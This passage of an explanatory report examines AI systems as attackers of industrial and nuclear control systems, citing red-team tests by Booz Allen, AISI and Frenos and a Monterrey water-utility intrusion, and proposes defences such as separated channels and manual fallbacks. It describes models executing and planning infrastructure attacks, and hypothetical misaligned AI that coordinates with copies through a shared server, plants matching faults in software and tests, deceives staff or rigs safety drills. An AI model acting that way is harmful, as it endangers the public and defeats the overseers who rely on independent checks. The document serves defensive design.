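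Firewalls and separated networks slowed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Such a setting is useful against an AI attacker as long as nobody can change it over the network. However, the models often found another method or route when blocked.

Booz Allen calls these findings preliminary. It chose the objectives and built the factory, and nobody has independently repeated the tests. It also has a commercial interest, since in September Booz Allen (2026) launched a product to defend against AI attackers. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, so the results may not apply to a plant with stronger access controls.

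The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, has a test called "Cooling Tower" that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both failed it. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Their failure was therefore weak evidence that the control system itself was hard to attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it.

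The improvement came from an update to the same model, but a change in the surrounding software can matter just as much. In September, Booz Allen tested 18 models on a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. The model ranked 15th matched the leader when the firm gave it a set of attack tools, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A plant owner therefore can't judge an AI attacker by its model alone.

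Frenos, another security company, tested planning rather than execution by giving ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asking them for attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best US model with openly available weights did so in only 5.2 per cent. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, so a plan Frenos counted as workable might still fail at a real plant.

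### The Monterrey intrusion

A real intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was less successful. An unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026, during a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data.

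The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a gateway to the utility's control systems and identified it as important without being told what it was. It then researched the gateway and tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

Dragos sells industrial security, but its conclusion is fairly restrained: current AI models offer no new ways of attacking industrial systems, though they make those systems easier for an intruder to find. AI also shortened the work, because Claude could write, test and correct its tools within hours. It is encouraging that good passwords were enough to stop the attack at the gateway, but a single password was the gateway's only protection.

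To damage a plant, an attacker must do more than reach its control system. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and described many modern attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security concludes that knowledge of the machinery is the "scarce ingredient". In one case, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer. In another, the developers of malware aimed at Israeli water plants never finished the part meant to do the damage.

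AI could make this knowledge less scarce. At Monterrey, Claude explained the significance of industrial equipment to someone who apparently knew little about it. Kaspersky also warns that industrial companies are putting their engineering problems into public AI models, and expects attackers to benefit eventually. But the Monterrey case does not show that Claude could have worked out how to keep a reactor's main system and its backup from acting, which is much harder than recognising a gateway.

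### An AI attacker and the one in nuclear rules

The published rules on the US design basis threat include cyber attack but give no details about it, so an AI can be compared closely only with the armed attackers they describe.

| | Armed attackers in the rules | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Secret, but no more than private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat | As many copies as the available computers can run |
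| Speed | Must travel to the plant and get past its barriers | Can act within minutes on a poorly protected network |
| Patience | Can prepare for a long time, but an assault may allow only one try | Can keep trying while it has computers and nobody stops it |
| Knowledge | Know enough about the plant to find vital equipment | Broad technical knowledge, but may lack details of the plant |
| Body | Can carry weapons and explosives | None, so needs machines or people for physical work |

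The number of attackers matters most if they can work together. Suppose a plant uses one AI agent on its main system and another on its backup, and the owner believes the two are isolated. If both can write files to the same server, they could use it to exchange messages and coordinate an attack, so the owner could not assume they would act independently just because nobody had meant to connect them.

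A fast attacker weakens defences that rely on discovering the first intrusion before the second. At Beaver Valley, staff took six days to conclude that they could not rule out that someone had tampered with a valve. If an AI needed 16 minutes for each channel, about the time one of Booz Allen's runs took, it could reach two in about half an hour, and a monthly test would almost certainly come too late.

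An unreliable attacker is still dangerous if it can keep trying. If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success at each attempt, as in AISI's simulation, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Defenders who noticed the first failure and fixed the weakness could greatly reduce that figure, but AISI's simulation included no such defenders.

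Nuclear rules already assume that attackers can find the equipment they need to destroy, so an AI attacker may not know more than the rules assume. But AI could give more people that knowledge. Owners might reasonably have treated well-informed attackers as rare, which is harder to justify if anyone can ask a capable model about the plant's equipment.

The AI's main disadvantage is that it has no body, so it cannot bridge a relay contact with a wire or cut a chain on a valve. A networked machine can partly make up for this, as the robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory did, but most relay cabinets have no such machine nearby, and there an AI would usually need a person's help.

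### Reaching the plant through people

An AI could try to get that help by persuading or deceiving a plant employee. According to Yeni Safak, Frenos advises utilities to make sure AI systems cannot get past their login checks through automated social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

Nuclear staff have training, colleagues and a strong personal interest in keeping the plant safe, so most would probably refuse an open request to sabotage it. But an AI could pose as a manager and ask for something that seems harmless, such as leaving a cabinet unlocked for a contractor.

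An AI can also approach many people at once. Suppose a plant has 500 employees, each with a 1 in 500 chance of doing what the AI asks and a 1 in 10 chance of reporting it. If the AI approaches them one by one and the first report ends the attempt, it has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a helper. If it contacts all 500 at once, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. About 50 people would also report the message, so the plant could still prevent the harm if it responded before the helper acted.

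Persuasion also affects the test of independence. In the earlier example with three channels, an attacker confined to networks could not defeat the hardwired backup, but an attacker who controlled the maintenance crew could defeat everything. An AI confined to networks could do the same if it can persuade or deceive one technician who works on all three channels. The owner should therefore not assume that an AI cannot influence staff just because it has no body.

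### One AI model behind several channels

Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, told NDTV that nuclear plants, including some in India, already use a lot of AI in design, safety and operations. He gave no examples, so it is unclear how much of this AI could affect a protection system or its backup. Small modular reactors, a newer type, are more automated than traditional plants, and operators may be able to run some of them remotely. The IAEA also uses AI in its inspections, and experts check the results.

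The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in industrial control. The guidance accepts that AI may save money and improve decisions, but warns that an AI model of an industrial process can drift from how the process really behaves. If the main system and the backup took their limits from such a model, both could become wrong at the same time.

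Two vendors can easily end up using the same AI without planning to. Suppose three companies provide most of the capable models. If each vendor chooses one of these companies at random, they have a one in three chance of choosing the same one. If each vendor uses two of the three, they will share at least one.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

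This matters when engineers compare two models' answers to catch mistakes, because they will miss a mistake if both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose both models are wrong on 50 design questions. If they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, 30 of those mistakes would go unnoticed. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might also tend to choose them.

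Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A dependency list based on company names would have counted the two models as separate.

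Using one AI to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If a vendor's AI makes a mistake in a safety calculation, a regulator's AI might therefore accept it.

Code written by AI shows the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, a single program had an 88 per cent chance of passing all the remaining tests, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. That was only 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from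 the same model, this share was 24 per cent.

Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Programs were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest values the specification allowed. An attacker who can choose the inputs would try these first.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models are more independent of each other. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The difference may come from the tasks, since one study used multiple-choice questions and the other used programs. So an owner can't assume that buying the two best models will give independent results.

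Using different agent systems, not just different models, helps only a little. When Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment, 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of pairs from different agent systems. These figures count only pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

These figures all concern accidental mistakes. Someone who had tampered with a widely used model could choose the mistakes, much as fast16 corrupted engineers' simulations, and a misaligned model might do so without any outside attacker. If such a model helped write the main system's software and the backup's test procedure, it could put a fault in the software and make sure the test missed a matching fault in the backup. Separating the two vendors might not prevent this, because copies of the same model tend to produce similar work even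 if they never communicate.

Even a hardwired backup can have this dependency. Its relays run no software, but an AI may have drawn the wiring diagram, calculated the pressure at which the circuit acts, or written the instructions technicians follow to test it.

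## Applying the design rules to a backup that AI cannot control

An AI system that writes maintenance instructions for several channels can make them fail together, even if they share no equipment, supplier or staff. The earlier example of a plant with three channels shows how much an owner can gain by separating them, and how one shared AI can undo that gain.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the original plant, the smallest defeating set was the maintenance crew, because one crew serviced all three channels. As before, any one channel can shut down the plant, and controlling any one of a channel's dependencies defeats that channel. Each row of the table builds on the row above. The letters stand for vendors (V), the network (N), test equipment (T), crews (C), rooms (R), the panel's display (D), an AI system (A) and people who write procedures (P).

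| Change | Protection system | Hardwired backup | Manual panel | Smallest defeating set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | V1, N, T, C | V2, C, R | D, C, R | 1: C |
| Separate crews | V1, N, T, C1 | V2, C2, R | D, C3, R | 2: R and one of V1, N, T, C1 |
| Separate rooms | V1, N, T, C1 | V2, C2, R2 | D, C3, R3 | 3: one from each channel |
| One AI writes all three crews' procedures | V1, N, T, C1, A | V2, C2, R2, A | D, C3, R3, A | 1: A |
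| A person writes the backup's procedures instead | V1, N, T, C1, A | V2, C2, R2, P1 | D, C3, R3, A | 2: A and one of V2, C2, R2, P1 |
| A different person writes the panel's procedures | V1, N, T, C1, A | V2, C2, R2, P1 | D, C3, R3, P2 | 3: one from each channel |

Separate crews help only if no single supervisor can change all three crews' work. The next weak point is the room that holds both the backup and the panel. Moving the panel elsewhere increases the size of the set to three, the maximum for a plant with three channels.

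If an AI instructs all three crews, one bad actor is again enough to compromise all three systems. The AI could tell two crews to raise the pressures at which the protection system and the backup act, and tell the third to calibrate the panel's display to read low. An experienced technician might question a strange limit, but the crews don't see each other's instructions, so the separation that hinders a dishonest technician also makes the pattern harder to notice.

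Clark and Rowland recommend making a matrix that shows which digital equipment each plant function depends on, then comparing it with the plant before the new equipment was installed. They warn that a single controller in charge of three well-protected systems would bypass the existing defence in depth. An AI that writes procedures has the same effect, but it may run on an office computer and never appear in a list of control equipment. The owner should therefore also list who or what writes the procedures.

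The owner can make an attacker need three compromises again without banning the AI. The AI can still write the protection system's procedures, as long as a different person writes each of the other two sets. If one engineer wrote both, an attacker would need to compromise only that engineer and one of the protection system's dependencies.

### Which rules still work against an attacker

| Rule | Did its value depend on faults being accidental? | Condition on which it survives |
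|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Partly. A fire may stay in one room, but an attacker can visit several. | No one person, key or network gives access to more than one channel. |
| Different designs | Largely. An attacker can look for a separate flaw in each. | The attacker cannot reach every design, or anything they have in common. |
| Fixed logic | No, for attacks over a network. | The attacker cannot reach the cabinet, its parts, its drawings or its settings. |
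| One-way links | No. The hardware blocks incoming data from any source. | There is no other way in, including laptops and portable drives. |
| Safe default states | Largely. Designers assumed that false trips would be rare. | The plant is safe when stopped and can withstand repeated trips. |
| Local manual control | Partly. It assumes that operators know the plant's true state. | Operators have accurate readings and enough time, and no computer can override them. |
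| Independent gauges | Partly. Chance errors seldom agree with each other. | The whole path, including calibration, avoids the equipment being checked, and somebody reads the gauge. |
| Two-person work | Partly. Two people seldom make the same slip by chance. | The two judge separately and do not rely on the same false instructions. |
| Regular testing | Largely. Random faults do not hide from tests or wait until one is over. | Other people run the tests, with other instruments, at times the attacker cannot predict. |

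Fixed logic and one-way links hold up best because they remove a route of attack rather than make simultaneous failures unlikely. This also makes them well suited to stopping an AI attacker, which has no body and so cannot tamper with the equipment by hand.

The Australian Signals Directorate and foreign partners wrote *CI Fortify* (2026) to advise operators on isolating vital systems. Under its definition of physical separation, separate networks cannot share switches, routers or computers, and nobody should be able to control the backup generators from a less critical network. Owners can easily overlook shared services, such as the server that checks passwords or the one that sets the clocks.

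The same guidance recommends isolating all vital systems in one test, because testing only some of them may not reveal every dependency. Suppose two pumping stations get the time from the office network, and each can get it from the other if its own office link fails. Both stations will pass a test that cuts one link at a time, but cutting both links together leaves neither with a source of time.

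Two-person work is a cheaper alternative for a plant that can't afford three crews. If nobody in the original plant could work on a safety channel alone, an attacker would need two technicians to go along with a false request instead of one. Suppose each has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so. If they judge the request separately, both will go along with it once in 250,000 times. If the second technician just follows the first, or both trust the same AI-written work order, the chance that both go along is still about 1 in 500.

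### Staff who can work without AI

Manual control also depends on the people who use it. If operators cannot run the plant without an AI's advice, the AI belongs on the panel's list of dependencies, even if it did not write the panel's procedures. In the last row of the redesign, this dependency would reduce the smallest defeating set from three to two, because the AI already writes the protection system's procedures.

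*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) counts human oversight as a real safeguard only if the manual route has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. If an organisation has let the manual process lapse, the paper calls its fallback "fictional". This test is useful because a written plan can stay unchanged for years while the people who could carry it out retire.

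**Ability.** CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend teaching staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This is good advice for accidental errors, but against an attacker, the other sensors must also be out of the AI's reach.

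A crew's ability to run the plant by hand depends partly on how quickly it can take over. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about chemical plants, suggests setting a target such as stable manual control within 30 minutes. If a tank will overflow in 20 minutes, a crew that needs 30 minutes to work out what is happening cannot use the backup in time, even if every switch works.

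**Practice.** The forum post proposes requiring a plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI. Operators would keep their ordinary screens, hardwired alarms and written procedures, but lose the AI's suggested settings and its sorting of alarms. The plant would record how long they took to gain control, how many errors they made and what share of staff had taken part in a drill.

That last figure can be misleading. If one operator in five has practised and the plant assigns operators at random to shifts of four, about 41 per cent of shifts will have no practised operator. A better requirement is at least two practised people on every shift, so that the shift still has the skill if one of them is absent or compromised. The AI should not choose the drill's scenario or mark the results, since a misaligned system could avoid testing the faults it might cause.

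No one knows how much skill chemical plant operators have already lost. The forum post describes a hypothetical drill in which operators take much longer than expected to regain control. It relies mainly on evidence from aviation and medicine that people's manual skills decline when they supervise automation for long periods.

**Authority.** Staff also need permission to distrust the AI before they can prove anything is wrong. In the forum proposal, the operator at the console can declare an AI emergency without waiting for the AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long to keep the AI off, and cybersecurity staff investigate but cannot veto urgent safety decisions. Reasons to declare an emergency could include unstable control, missing sensor data and an operator's sense that the AI's advice conflicts with what is happening in the plant.

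Permission may not be enough, though. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in which a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but people walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. The man later died. Plant operators have training that passengers lack, but the case supports giving them regular practice as well as formal authority.

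Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible and the harm was physical, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, rather than the legal authority. The two models came from different laboratories, but they could still share errors, so the percentages are approximate.

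If staff have the authority to switch off the AI, an attacker can make a healthy AI behave strangely so that they turn it off. This risk is tolerable only if the plant can run safely without the AI. Under the forum post's proposal, the AI would return after an emergency first as an adviser, while people keep control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

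The redesign made it harder for an attacker to block a shutdown, but no harder to force one. Because any one channel can shut down the plant, one dependency was enough to force a shutdown in every row of the table. A reactor owner may accept this, but at a waterworks or on a power grid, the shutdown may be the harm the attacker wants.

If the channels were fully separate, a two-out-of-three vote would make forcing a shutdown as hard as blocking one. However, an operator at the manual panel could no longer stop the plant alone.

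Another approach is to limit how much any one control can shut down. Suppose a town has four equal pumping stations, each with its own local controls, and can manage with three. An attacker would have to take over at least two stations to cause a shortage. This protection disappears if one AI controls the pumps at all four.

Switching off the AI is also different from switching off the plant. At a waterworks, the safest response to a suspect AI is usually to keep the pumps running under ordinary controls or by hand. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state. Perez objects that such rules seldom define a safe state. For a waterworks, the definition should include a minimum supply of clean water.

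Operators can set that minimum in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate tells them to identify critical customers and decide how much power or water each needs. In its example, a fictional electricity company isolates its controls in five steps, starting with remote workers' access and ending with complete disconnection. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each step. Isolating in steps suits a grid better than a single switch because the early steps cause little disruption and staff can take them on weak evidence.

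People have less time to act with electricity than with water. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second, which is too fast for manual control. The grid therefore needs local controls that adjust generators' output automatically, and relays that disconnect some customers if the frequency falls too far. Those relays should not accept commands over a network. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's tests, a model identified a possible way to impersonate a device that one protective relay kept trying to contact.

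Stored water gives people more time. Suppose a town uses 10 million litres a day, has 20 million in storage, and can pump 6 million a day by hand. The storage makes up the missing 4 million and runs out after five days. For the storage to last three months, staff would have to pump almost 9.8 million litres a day, or the town would have to use less. A manual mode that works in a short drill may therefore supply far too little water in a long emergency.

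Water is also harder to ration. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that an energy utility with reduced capacity can choose which customers to supply, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way. Help Net Security reports that attackers have already disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

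### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to consider the disruption that a shutdown could cause and test, every year, a plan for continuing to operate without the AI. These requirements covered most of what a waterworks would need, but the bill did not require the fallback to be out of the AI's reach.

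Legislators later removed the requirement that operators be able to return to human control, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The enacted text, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator can write after the AI is in use.

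Government advice goes further than the law, though it is not binding. CISA and its partners say operators should be able to return any process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual control, and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. They also suggest contracts that let the operator, rather than the vendor, switch off AI features.

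Broader plans for isolation are more demanding. In 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* encouraged operators to prepare to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. CISA launched a similar programme in May 2026, telling operators to assume that attackers already have some access to their control networks. These plans mainly address hostile states and criminals, but removing outside connections would also cut off an AI that runs in a vendor's data centre.

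Isolation does not remove an attacker who is already inside, or an AI running on the plant's own servers. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage, a company that sells security products, makes the point about attackers in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Isolation also makes it harder to install security updates and, like a one-way link, can increase the use of portable drives.

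Researchers have proposed similar backups. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends manual overrides and analogue fail-safes for water and energy systems, but not a full return to manual operation. Perez wants AI-independent fallbacks in case an attempt to stop an AI fails. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven had binding requirements to be able to stop a system.

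### Objections on cost, efficiency and speed

The strongest objection for a small utility is that separate crews, rooms and suppliers cost money every year to guard against an attack that may never come. The utility could start with the cheapest changes that increase the size of the smallest defeating set, such as two-person work and procedures written by different people, and give a hardwired backup only to equipment that could cause serious harm.

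Lost efficiency is a weaker objection, because a plant can keep using AI for planning and maintenance as long as the backup doesn't depend on it. Drills also reduce output very little. If AI raises a plant's production by 5 per cent, running without it for three days a year lowers annual output by about 0.04 per cent. Keeping enough skilled staff is likely to cost much more.

HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* argues that some modern infrastructure is too complex to run without machine learning. If that is true of a plant, a manual panel will not let people run it without AI. The owner would have to simplify the process, divide it into parts that people can run, or find a lower level of service that ordinary automation can maintain. Switching to another company's AI would help if the first one went offline, but the two might share errors, and the plant would still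 depend on AI.

People are also slower than AI, and an attack can reach a control network in minutes, but a backup only has to act before the plant reaches a dangerous state. If a tank takes three hours to overflow, an operator who notices within an hour and needs 30 minutes to act is fast enough. A pressure surge that could burst a pipe in seconds is too fast for an operator and needs a mechanical relief valve.

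Turning off AI could also remove a fast defence against intruders. An owner can still keep an AI that watches the network through a one-way link and alerts staff. An AI that can block traffic or change settings on every channel may respond faster, but it would be a smallest defeating set by itself.
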